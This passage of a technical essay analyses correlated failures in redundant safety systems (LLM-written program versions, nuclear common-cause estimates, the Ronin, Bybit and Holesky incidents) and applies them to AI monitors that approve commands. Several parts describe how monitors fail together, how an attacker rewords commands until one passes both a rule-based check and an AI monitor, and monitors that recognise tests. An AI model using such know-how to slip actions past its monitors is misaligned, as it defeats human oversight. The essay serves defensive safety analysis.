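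Some pairs of models did much better, with groups of five drawn from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash capturing 69%. But reliability also depends on how good each voter is. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Adding a weaker voter can therefore make the system less reliable, even if the two models make somewhat different mistakes.

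Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of these failures had the same cause. The programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Different test inputs might have made the same programs fail together, so the 16 patterns may not show useful diversity.

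The 44% figure depends on which problems and models were tested. Nogueira and colleagues removed problems that most programs solved or that most failed, so the figure describes problems of medium difficulty. They did not test the largest models, and several of the models they tested are now old. Stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, so newer ones might do better. On the other hand, competition problems have precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, while deciding whether a command is harmful is much vaguer. Vagueness can cause shared mistakes, which is why Knight and Leveson took care to remove it.

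For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original anti-missile specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-input screening. In the million-input test, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The main cause was a geometrical shortcut in many of the programs, which found the smallest circle around three points by using the circle that passes through all three, even though that circle is sometimes larger than necessary. Programs written in different languages by different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

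Voting in threes cut the average from 387 failures per million to 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming is useful, but it is weaker because much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which the designers could also have removed after testing. That program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the 387; the other 47 averaged about 173. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have left less than one failure per million.

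### A second channel that is "possibly perfect"

All these results make it hard to justify multiplying two failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid even if the two components fail on exactly the same inputs. The idea came from Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults. Its target was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, a demand being an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

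Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it will never fail, however many demands it meets. Their argument has four steps:

1. The reactor fails to shut down only if both A and B fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so a joint failure requires B to be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The chance of a joint failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
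4. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the chance of a joint failure is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The argument avoids the problem of shared difficulty because the third step already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The bound is therefore no lower when an imperfect B rarely fails.

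Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may depend on each other. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the designers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults that affect both systems. The chance of failure is then at most about C + P_A × P_B, where P_A is the assessor's probability that A fails on a demand and P_B the probability that B is imperfect. With C at one in 100,000 and the other figures as before, this limit is about two in 100,000.

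As P_A and P_B shrink, C soon makes up most of the total. If P_A and P_B both fell to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly over one in 100,000. The value of C is a judgement by Littlewood and Rushby, who set it no lower partly because British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system. Nuclear engineers also try to estimate shared failures from operating records, using a number called the beta factor.

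An alternative from Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) does not require the assessor's doubts to be independent. If an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure on a demand is below the product of the two limits, one in 100 million. That leaves a doubt of up to 15%, the sum of the doubts about A and B, and the system could be much worse if that doubt is justified.

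### Could an AI monitor be possibly perfect?

The five monitors in the running example each approve 10% of harmful commands, so they are certainly imperfect and P_B is 1. The bound is then no better than A's failure rate alone. Such a monitor may still be useful, but this argument can't show that it is. Littlewood and Rushby hold that even a single failure found during final testing invalidates the claim of perfection, and that the developer then has to replace the whole component.

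Suppose a new monitor rejects all of 3,000 harmful test commands. An assessor starts with a 50% belief that it is perfect, and thinks that an imperfect one would miss one command in 1,000. The clean record then reduces the probability of imperfection to about 5%. But if an imperfect monitor would miss only one command in 100,000, the probability falls only to 49%, because such a monitor would usually pass the test too. Testing alone is therefore a poor way to support a claim of perfection, even before the assessor allows for a hostile monitor that recognises tests.

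The stronger evidence Littlewood and Rushby have in mind is a very simple design, a formal specification and a computer-checked proof that the program meets the specification. They suggest this evidence could support a probability of imperfection between 1% and 0.01%. A language model is far from simple, and it is hard to see what its specification would be, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful command.

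A monitor that works as its designers intended can still cause harm if it checks the wrong property. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. The Airbus A300 had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

A small rule-based program is a more promising candidate. It could reject every command that deletes a backup, and engineers could try to prove that it does. Ghanem argues that, for the types of flaw they cover, such fixed checks and formal proofs do not share a language model's blind spots. If the company is 99% sure that the program is perfect and pairs it with a monitor that approves 10% of harmful commands, the chance that a command deletes a backup is at most 0.1 × 0.01 + C, or 0.1% plus C. This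 bound applies only to the deletion of backups. C has to cover anything the two checks share, such as the program that passes commands to both.

The calculation also assumes that commands arrive at random. An attacker who discovers a flaw in the rule-based program will send commands that exploit it, and can keep rewording them until one also gets past the AI monitor. B's imperfection then affects which commands arrive, so the fourth step of the argument no longer holds. The second step, that a deletion requires the rule-based program to be imperfect, still holds. Against this attacker, the company can claim only that the chance of failure is at most 1% plus C, and the AI monitor does not improve that bound.

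## How nuclear plants estimate shared failures from operating records

Knight and Leveson showed that redundant programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but a safety case also needs an estimate of how much more often. Since the 1980s, nuclear engineers have tried to estimate this for pumps, valves and generators from records of real failures. Their estimates are used in probabilistic risk assessment, which sets out the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core and estimates the probability of each. This method doesn't assume a limit on how many components can fail, so it needs a probability for each number of pumps that could fail together.

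Analysts can easily include some dependencies, such as a power supply shared by two pumps. They add the supply to the model and let its failure stop both pumps. Common-cause failure covers shared causes that the model leaves out, such as a design error, a bad batch from one manufacturer or a crew that makes the same mistake on every pump. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines the term as the failure of several redundant components through a shared cause within the period when the plant needs them. If the plant needs its pumps for 24 hours, a pump failure in the first hour and another in the tenth count as a common-cause failure if they share a cause.

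### Beta factors and alpha factors

The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that also take out the others in its group. Suppose a reactor has three emergency pumps, any one of which is enough, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If beta is 0.05, then 5% of each pump's failures stop all three pumps, and the other 95% are independent. The chance that no pump starts is about:

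0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)³ ≈ 0.00005

Multiplying the three failure rates gives one in a billion, which is 50,000 times lower. The same calculation for other numbers of pumps gives:

| Pumps | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if beta is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The second pump makes the system about 20 times safer. The third removes less than 2% of the remaining risk, and the fourth less than 0.002%. Halving beta, perhaps by separating the pumps or giving them to different maintenance crews, would halve the risk, which adding more pumps after the second could not do.

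The fourth pump looks so useless partly because the beta factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every pump. In reality it may disable two and spare the rest. Most American assessments therefore use alpha factors or a related set of ratios. The alpha factor α_k is the share of failure events in which exactly *k* components of the group fail through the same cause:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

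Here *n_k* is the number of events that disabled exactly *k* components, and *m* is the size of the group. Suppose groups of three pumps have had 1,000 failure events, of which 950 disabled one pump, 30 disabled two and 20 disabled all three. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

Alpha factors and beta factors are not interchangeable, because alpha factors count events and beta factors count failed components. The 1,000 events disabled 1,070 pumps, of which 950 failed alone, 60 in pairs and 60 in triples. The 120 pumps that failed with others make up 11% of the total. If each pump still fails once in 1,000 demands, a beta factor of 0.11 would put the chance of losing all three pumps at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. But only 60 of the 1,070 pumps failed in triples, so the better estimate is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, about half as high.

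### From an event report to a published estimate

Shared failures are hard to count because they are rare and the reports are often ambiguous. Idaho National Laboratory maintains the US database of common-cause failures for the NRC. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how a report is converted into a number.

The estimates come from event reports that plant operators file with the NRC and from an industry database of equipment failures. Two analysts review each event to decide whether it was a common-cause failure and to code it. A risk analyst then checks the results for consistency, and outside experts, usually from industry, review them last.

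The analysts code both a cause and a coupling factor, the condition that lets one cause affect several components, such as a shared design, maintenance schedule, procedure, crew or environment. Choosing the cause can be difficult. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an example from the NRC's coding manual in which a pump fails because of high humidity. A steam leak had made the room humid, and maintenance workers had not sealed the pump's control cabinet properly. The database usually records the most visible cause, here the humidity, because operators' reports often don't identify a deeper one.

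Some events are hard to count because they were only partly shared failures. For example, one pump fails and inspectors find similar but milder damage in the other. Analysts describe such an event with an impact vector, a list of probabilities for how many components the shared cause disabled. If they think there is a 10% chance that the second pump would have failed too, they count the event as 0.1 of a double failure and 0.9 of a single one. They base the probabilities on how badly each component had deteriorated, how likely it is that the cause was the same, and how close together the failures were. They rate the timing as 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0.

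Analysts also have to apply records from groups of one size to groups of another. Going from a larger group to a smaller one takes only counting. If a shared cause disabled two pumps out of three, a randomly chosen pair from that group would have lost both pumps with probability 1/3 and one pump with probability 2/3. Going from a smaller group to a larger one requires an assumption, because a record of two failed pumps can't show whether a third would have failed. Analysts supply a "mapping up" factor, the probability that the cause would have disabled one more. The recommended maximum was 0.85 until a 2003 review found this very conservative and reduced it to 0.50. At the new maximum, losing both pumps of a pair counts as 0.50 of a triple failure in a group of three instead of 0.85, which reduces the number of triple failures inferred from the same records by about 40%.

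Even with this borrowing, many component types have too few shared failures for a direct estimate. The analysts therefore start with a prior distribution, a range of plausible alpha factors derived from many component types together, and update it with the records for each type. For years nobody outside the programme could check how the analysts had built the priors. According to Ma and colleagues, the best description was a white paper from January 2010.

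The prior affects an estimate most when there are few recorded failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives estimates based on failures between 2006 and 2020, including estimates for the steam-driven pumps that supply emergency water to the steam generators in pressurised-water reactors. Only five reactors had more than one such pump, and over the 15 years the relevant records contained no shared failures and at most one independent failure. The published alpha factors for these pumps are therefore identical to the prior or very close to it. An earlier version also used data from plants with only one such pump, where a shared failure is impossible, and Ma and Kvarfordt corrected this.

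The analysts have also had to decide how far back the records should go. The 2003 update used failures from 1985 onward, the 2005 update from 1991 and the 2009 update from 1997, each time to leave out earlier years with many more shared failures. The 2020 update adopted a rolling window of 15 years. Dropping old failures is reasonable if plants have really improved, since those failures would then have little relevance to present equipment, but it also leaves less evidence about events that were already rare.

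### What the records give for a motor-driven pump

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an alpha factor of 0.0107 for both motor-driven pumps of a pair failing to start, which means that about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps. If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, and both face every demand, shared causes disable the pair about 2.1 times in 100,000 demands. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail together 0.1 times in 100,000 demands.

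The figure of 0.0107 is a mean, and the uncertainty around such a mean can be large. If it came from three double failures among 280 events, for example, sampling error alone would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.002 to 0.031. That interval would not include the uncertainty from judgements made in the coding, the impact vectors and the mapping.

The figure also depends on what caused the failure:

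| Cause of the pump failure | Alpha factor for a pair |
|---|---|
| All causes together | 0.0107 |
| Design, manufacture or installation | 0.0152 |
| Human error or poor procedures | 0.0194 |
| Environment | 0.0347 |

The figures for all three specific causes in the table are higher than the overall figure, which is a weighted average. The two remaining groups, faults inside a component and a miscellaneous category, bring that average down. An engineer can infer little about one pump from wear inside another, but debris in the water they both draw on can stop both.

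### The 2026 revisions and their critics

Figures like these are causal alpha factors, which Idaho National Laboratory developed after plant operators complained that the general alpha factor included irrelevant causes. When a component fails because of poor management, the NRC assesses how much risk the failure revealed. The result depends heavily on the chance that a redundant component could have failed as well. Operators argued that if a storm disabled one pump, design errors at other plants should not affect the assessment.

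Ma and colleagues also reported a second revision, which replaces the single pooled prior with separate priors for pumps, valves, generators and strainers (filters that keep debris out of the water supply). The average values in the new priors are 40–70% lower than in the old one for pumps and generators, and two to three times higher for strainers. Once the failure records are added, the final estimates for pumps are 10–70% lower than before. A change of that size would lower the motor-driven pump's figure from 0.0107 to between 0.003 and 0.010, with no new evidence about the pump itself. Using separate priors still seems justified, because there was little reason to expect a pump to behave like a strainer.

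Ma and colleagues recommend the component-specific priors for the next update, which will use failures from 2011 to 2025. They prefer these priors to the causal alpha factors even for assessing individual events, because the causal factors combine dissimilar components and the cause categories often don't match the management failings that the NRC investigates.

Wishart works at EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry, and Kiper and Beckton work at the reactor supplier Westinghouse. Operators benefit from lower estimates, but much of the criticism in their review concerns errors that anyone can check. The database allows only one cause for each failure, although most failures have several. Analysts sometimes gave a shared failure one cause code and the individual failures within it another. The database has two shared failures with an unknown cause and about 438 independent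 ones. Wishart and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that analysts worked harder to find a cause when several components had failed, rather than that unknown causes are hardly ever shared.

Wishart and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the entries in the causal data have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. The error factor compares the upper end of the plausible range with its middle, so a factor of 20 means that the true value could plausibly be 20 times the central estimate. They would treat such entries as undetermined and remove them. Where a plant still needs a number, they suggest asking experts, so judgement would again replace the records.

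Their objection to how risk models treat extreme weather and similar events is more basic. From 2006 to 2020, such conditions caused 21 shared failures and about 64 independent ones, giving an alpha factor of 0.219 for a pair, roughly ten times the average. The models assume these failures happen at random during any emergency. But the debris that blocks the pumps' water supply may also have caused the emergency, so the pumps can fail when the plant needs them. Wishart and colleagues would model these failures as consequences of the event.

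The estimates have become harder to improve because shared failures are now rarer. In the US database, they fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, and failures of a whole group fell from five a year to one every two years. Ma and colleagues expect that there will be too few failures to support the present method and that a new one may be necessary.

### How regulators limit the credit for redundancy

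Regulators limit how far operators can rely on such estimates. When one redundant component fails, an operator naturally tests the others and, if they work, argues that the failure was isolated. The NRC gives no credit for those successful tests when it assesses the risk from the failure. It reasons that no event at the plants it assesses this way has ended in core damage, so if it treated working equipment as certain to work, every assessment would find zero risk.

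Operators have spent considerable resources on showing that the other components were sound or contained slightly different parts. The NRC responds with the example of two motor-operated valves maintained under the same badly controlled procedure. The first valve fails because a worker set a switch incorrectly. An inspection shows that the second valve's switch is set correctly, but the same procedure could have led someone to install its packing wrongly, so the cause is shared even if the faulty part is different. The NRC concedes that its approach can overestimate or underestimate the risk, and describes it as a decision about process until better methods exist.

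Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the reliability that an operator can claim for a single system, however much redundancy the system contains. This limit, the "common cause cut-off", is typically between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100,000. In its guidance *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), ONR tells inspectors not to accept unrealistic claims for multiple redundant systems. A claim beyond that range should be exceptional and needs a very high level of justification. An operator who needs greater reliability has to consider adding a second system of a different kind.

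For the three pumps, the figure of 5 × 10⁻⁵ falls within ONR's range, but the 10⁻⁹ from multiplication is 10,000 times lower than the bottom of that range. Inspectors could use the cap to reject the 10⁻⁹ figure without knowing beta. ONR doesn't derive the range from failure statistics, and its ends differ by a factor of 100, which leaves plenty of room for judgement. But a cap is useful when there are too few records to estimate beta, because it prevents the operator from treating an absence of recorded shared failures as proof that they can't happen.

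Another way to choose beta without records is to use the checklist in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Assessors score a design against the checklist and convert the score into a beta factor. Better separation between channels, for instance, leads to a lower beta. The checklist makes the assessor's reasons visible and rewards sensible precautions, but the standard's conversion from points to a probability is still a judgement.

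### What carries over to AI

Part of the method could also be applied to AI monitors. A developer could send every monitor the same set of harmful test commands, count how many were approved by exactly one monitor, exactly two, and so on, and calculate alpha factors directly from those counts. The developer could then sort the joint errors by cause, such as shared training data or shared instructions.

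The NRC's argument about valves also applies to monitors. Suppose one monitor approves a harmful command because its text is in an unfamiliar language, and the developer then tests the other monitors on that command and they reject it. If all the monitors learned from similar data, they may still fail on commands in other languages, so the test doesn't show that the first failure was isolated.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. The paper lists the underlying model, training data, tools, safeguards and hosting as things an auditor may share with the system it audits. Each shared item can make both miss the same fault, and beta is the share of the auditor's misses that arise this way. If an auditor misses 20% of faults and beta is 0.9, shared causes account for 18 of those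 20 percentage points. Adding more auditors of the same kind cannot reduce the share of missed faults below 18%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander state that they assumed the 0.9 for an auditor from the same model family. They also assumed a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds. With these two values, they calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure resembles a result from nuclear risk assessment, but it isn't based on failure records. Their conclusion that the audit would find nothing in half of the fault classes is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on either value. They also acknowledge that auditors with nothing in common may still miss the same hard cases, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory implies, although their model treats such auditors as independent.

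Numbers are equally scarce in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which uses illustrative inputs to calculate safety bounds for AI agents with three layers of protection. One bound rises from 0.785 to 0.860 as the assumed rate at which any two layers fail together rises from 0.5% to 3%, so the system appears safer as shared failures become more common. The paper warns against using this bound to certify a system. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) instead borrows nuclear strategies that need no probabilities, such as dividing a system into compartments and designing it to fail safely.

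Nuclear plants have a similar gap for their own software, which is much more like an AI monitor than a pump is. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives separate guidance on hidden design defects that could disable several digital control systems at once. The NRC also asked Idaho National Laboratory to find out whether operating records could support failure estimates for digital systems, and in July 2026 Ma and colleagues described that work as exploratory.

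AI developers would first need comparable components. Idaho can combine failures from pumps at many reactors because the pumps do similar work and change slowly, but it still found that pumps, valves and strainers need separate priors. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may have different weaknesses, so no single model would have a 15-year record. Pooling several generations of models would produce a longer record, but someone would have to show that the older models' joint failures are still relevant to the new model.

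Idaho has so far counted shared failures within single reactor units, and Ma and colleagues report a belief that equipment in different units is less strongly coupled. But two companies that run the same AI model have monitors with identical weaknesses, even if the companies are far apart.

The records would also be harder to collect. An operator can see that a pump didn't start, but there may be no sign that anything went wrong when every monitor approves a harmful command. The worst joint failures are therefore the ones most likely to be missing from the count. Test commands with known answers solve this problem, but the alpha factors then describe only the commands that the testers thought of.

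Finally, an attacker would search for components that nobody has inspected and learn from failed attempts, unlike the causes of failure in the nuclear records. The closest parallel in those records is extreme weather, where the same event creates the emergency and disables the protection. Alpha factors estimated from ordinary mistakes would therefore probably underestimate how often monitors fail together under attack, and a longer record of ordinary mistakes would not correct the error.

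## Ronin, Bybit and Ethereum, where supposedly separate parties failed together

Nuclear engineers have records of pumps that failed together. People who guard cryptocurrency have fewer such records, and most of the failures they worry about are deliberate. They usually require several parties to approve a transfer, and they choose how many based on the number one attacker could take over. In three incidents between 2022 and 2025, the people making that choice overlooked something the parties shared.

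### Nine keys, four of them in one company

Sky Mavis built Ronin for its game Axie Infinity. Ronin is a blockchain, a transaction record that many computers maintain jointly. Users moved money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network through a "bridge", which released a withdrawal once five of nine validators (computers with their own secret signing keys) had signed it. On 23 March 2022 an attacker forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (tokens worth about a dollar each).

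The threshold of five was meant more to keep the bridge running than to stop attackers. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis chose it because some validators had fallen behind the rest of the network or become stuck while catching up. The safety argument was that no single organisation held five keys. Sky Mavis held four, which Ronin's *Back to Building* describes as too few to forge a withdrawal.

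The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling to serve a huge number of users and asked Axie DAO for help. Axie DAO allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so an attacker who got into Sky Mavis's systems through one employee could obtain all five signatures. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

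Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine, replaced its own validators and planned to require human involvement in very large withdrawals. It also increased the number of validators to 11, aiming for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause. That seems only partly right, since the attacker had to break into only one company. New validators help if other organisations run them and nobody else can sign for them, but ten more run by Sky Mavis would have made the bridge no safer.

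### The same nine keys as a count and as a list

Ronin had nine validator keys, and nine is 2 × 4 + 1, so a majority vote tolerates a fault limit of *f* = 4. The bridge is safe if an attacker has four keys, and still works if four validators are offline. The attacker had five keys, so the attack did not contradict the theorem, which covers at most four faults. The mistake was in the reasons for expecting no more than four compromised keys.

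Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing any given party within a year, independently of the others, and that a different organisation ran each of the validators outside Sky Mavis. The chance of a forged withdrawal then depends on what we treat as a party:

| What counts as a party | What the attacker has to capture | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine keys | Any five keys | About 1 in 80 million |
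| Each organisation | Sky Mavis and one other | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Each organisation, with Axie DAO's permission still in force | Sky Mavis | About 1 in 100 |

The 1% is invented, but if it were right, the forgotten permission would have made the theft about 20 times more likely. The permission didn't change the number of validators, the threshold or the security of any one key.

A fail-prone system replaces the single number *f* with a list of the sets of components that may fail together. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer used such lists in 1997 to study joint computation among people who don't trust each other. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, applied them to servers that store copies of the same data. In their definition, no listed set contains another, and at least one listed set contains all the components that are actually faulty. A limit of *f* is the special case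 in which the list consists of every group of *f* components. Malkhi and Reiter wanted to allow more selective lists because an attacker may be able to capture servers that are near each other or have the same administrators, and machines with identical hardware and software may be open to the same break-in.

The list also determines whether a voting rule can both stop every bad action and let every good one through. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, calls the first property safety and the second liveness. For a vote on a checkable fact, a rule can have both only if no two listed sets together contain every component.

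To see why, suppose that two listed sets, A and B, do cover every component. In one case, the action is bad and the members of A are faulty, so they approve it while all other components reject it. In another case, the action is good and the members of B are faulty. The components outside B approve it, those only in B reject it, and those in both sets approve it, as they did in the first case. The votes are identical in both cases, so whatever the rule decides is wrong in one of them.

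If no two listed sets together include every component, a system can accept a verdict once the components that gave it do not all belong to one listed set. At least one of them must then be sound, and a sound component gives the right answer on a checkable fact. The sound components can always reach a decision, because if they all belonged to one listed set, that set and the faulty components would together include every component, which the condition rules out. When the list contains every group of *f* components, the condition becomes *n* > 2*f*, the familiar requirement for a majority vote.

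Other tasks need stricter conditions. Malkhi and Reiter wanted anyone reading the stored data to get the latest version, which requires that no four listed sets together cover all the servers. This is because a reader may have to proceed without the slowest servers, and some of the servers that reply may have missed the last update.

We can number Sky Mavis's validators 1 to 4, Axie DAO's 5 and the rest 6 to 9. If one organisation can fail at a time, Ronin's original list is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5}, {6}, {7}, {8}, {9}. No two of these sets contain more than five of the nine validators between them, so the condition holds. The original threshold of five is the only one that works for this list, and it leaves no margin. With a threshold of four, Sky Mavis could forge withdrawals alone, and with six, it could stop all withdrawals by going offline.

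The permission from Axie DAO changed the list to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {6}, {7}, {8}, {9}. Any two sets now cover at most six of the nine validators, so a safe and live rule still exists, but it can't be a simple signature threshold. The threshold would have to be at least six to prevent forgery by the first group, and at most four for the bridge to keep working without that group. Requiring signatures from two different groups would meet both conditions, and requiring three of the five groups would tolerate the failure of any two. Either rule would have depended on knowing that the first five validators belonged together, which Sky Mavis had apparently forgotten.

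The same method applies to the company with five AI monitors. If three of them are copies of one model and the other two are different models, a fault in the first model can decide a majority vote, but a rule that requires agreement between two models is both safe and live. If three are copies of one model and two are copies of another, the two sets cover all five monitors, and no voting rule can be both. (Zanolini also considers separate lists for monitors that can be fooled into approving and into rejecting.)

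### Several signers and one screen at Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large store of ether in a wallet that required several employees to approve each transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) gives the threshold as at least three signers, and Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) gives it as three out of six. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, multiple signatures were required to make transfers secure. One stolen key or one dishonest employee would not be enough to move the ether.

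On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a legitimate transaction, and 401,347 ether and other assets left the wallet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean government. As far as anyone has reported, no signer was dishonest and nobody stole a signer's key. The attackers had altered the web interface of Safe{Wallet}, an outside supplier's product, so that it showed the signers a different transaction from the one they were signing.

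Bybit (2025) reported that the attackers had used the credentials of a developer at Safe, and that two outside investigators, Verichains and Sygnia, had found no break-in at Bybit. Bybit had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Safe accepted it. According to DL News, Safe rebuilt all its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials, and Sygnia found no weakness in the blockchain program that counted the signatures. That program worked correctly, since it received enough valid signatures.

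In the terms used for AI monitors, the signers were fooled rather than hostile. The number of hostile signers was zero, which is within any limit that a three-of-six rule could tolerate. If all six signers relied on the same interface, the correct list of sets of signers that could fail together has one entry, the set of all six. Requiring all six signatures would then have made no difference, because the same false screen could have deceived the other three signers.

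Separate ways of viewing the transaction would have helped more than extra signatures. Suppose six signers are split evenly among three interfaces, any three signers can approve a transfer, and an attacker can corrupt only one interface at a time. The attacker can then fool only two signers, and the other four can still approve genuine transfers. With only two interfaces and three signers on each, corrupting one interface would fool enough signers to approve a theft. Requiring approval from both groups would prevent this, but an attacker who corrupted either interface could then block every transfer.

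Bybit's signers may already have had a second source of information. They signed with hardware devices, and Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details there. A check that people routinely skip doesn't justify a separate entry in the list, even if they have the equipment for it. Bybit moved most of its funds out of its Safe wallets on the day of the theft and began to look for other suppliers. Changing supplier removes this weakness, but the list still has only one set if every signer uses the new supplier's interface.

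### Three programs and one missing address on Holesky

Ethereum has many more validators. Each deposits ether as a stake and votes on which blocks of transactions are valid. A block becomes final, meaning the network treats it as permanent, after validators with more than two-thirds of the stake support it in each of two rounds of voting. The first round "justifies" a checkpoint and the second finalises it. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* states that this rule assumes malicious or faulty validators hold less than a third of the stake.

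Ethereum also tries to avoid shared software faults through N-version programming on a large scale. Separate teams write the "execution clients", the programs that check whether transactions are valid, and operators choose which one to run. Five clients were in use on Holesky, a public network for testing changes before they reach the main one.

Holesky received the Pectra upgrade on 24 February 2025, three days after the Bybit theft. Three of the five execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for the contract that handles validators' deposits. *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) found that some clients used the main network's address and others had no setting for Holesky, so their address was all zeros. All three accepted an invalid block. The other two clients, Erigon and Reth, rejected it, but most validators used one of the faulty three.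 *The Pectra Holesky Incident* (Seri-Levi) reports that a supermajority of the network had endorsed the invalid block before the teams could issue a correction.

The clients' developers had worked separately, but from a common specification. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* says that the document introducing the new way of handling deposits specified the address only for the main network. Knight and Leveson had tried to rule out this sort of shared mistake. In *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, the Geth team adds that its client also lacked the address for Sepolia, another test network.

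ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* describes the evening from an operator's side. ChainSafe writes Lodestar, one of the programs that handle the voting, and ran validators with about 6% of the stake, all of them using Geth. An unrelated bug in Lodestar had taken many of these validators offline, and the team hurried to repair them so that the upgrade could become final. At 22:44 the invalid chain had 65% of the stake behind it, just short of the two-thirds threshold. By the time the team realised what was wrong, its repaired validators had voted and the chain was justified with 71%. The increase is about the size of ChainSafe's share, so the repaired validators may have taken the invalid chain past the threshold.

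ChainSafe then shut down all its validators to stop the second round from succeeding. Michael Sproul, who works on another voting program called Lighthouse, had already taken that team's validators offline for the same reason. The network avoided finalising an invalid history partly because people noticed the problem and took their validators offline, and the fault limit doesn't account for that kind of intervention.

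Recovery took two weeks. Validators that had voted for the invalid chain risked a penalty if they switched to the valid one, because Ethereum punishes conflicting votes. Beiko and Havel report that too few operators joined a coordinated attempt to switch and accept the penalties. Holesky reached finality again on 10 March, but so many validators were waiting to leave that the queue would have lasted about a year and a half, and developers replaced Holesky with a new network called Hoodi.

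The client teams are adding a standard way to compare their settings, and incompatible settings will now cause an error early. In *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, the Besu team advises client teams to stop relying on default values. ChainSafe planned to divide its validators equally among the five execution clients. If every operator on Holesky had done that, the invalid chain would have received 60% of the votes and the valid one 40%. Neither would have reached two-thirds, so the network would have stalled without endorsing an invalid block.

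Before the upgrade, it would have been natural to list each execution client as a separate set. Agreeing on a single chain is harder than voting on a fact, and requires that no three listed sets together cover the whole network. Signed votes don't remove this requirement on the internet, where nobody can tell a late message from one that was never sent. Five separate clients meet the requirement, since any three leave out two. Once Geth, Nethermind and Besu belong to one set, only three sets remain, and they cover the whole network. Holesky was then in the same position as the three generals, who cannot agree if one is a traitor.

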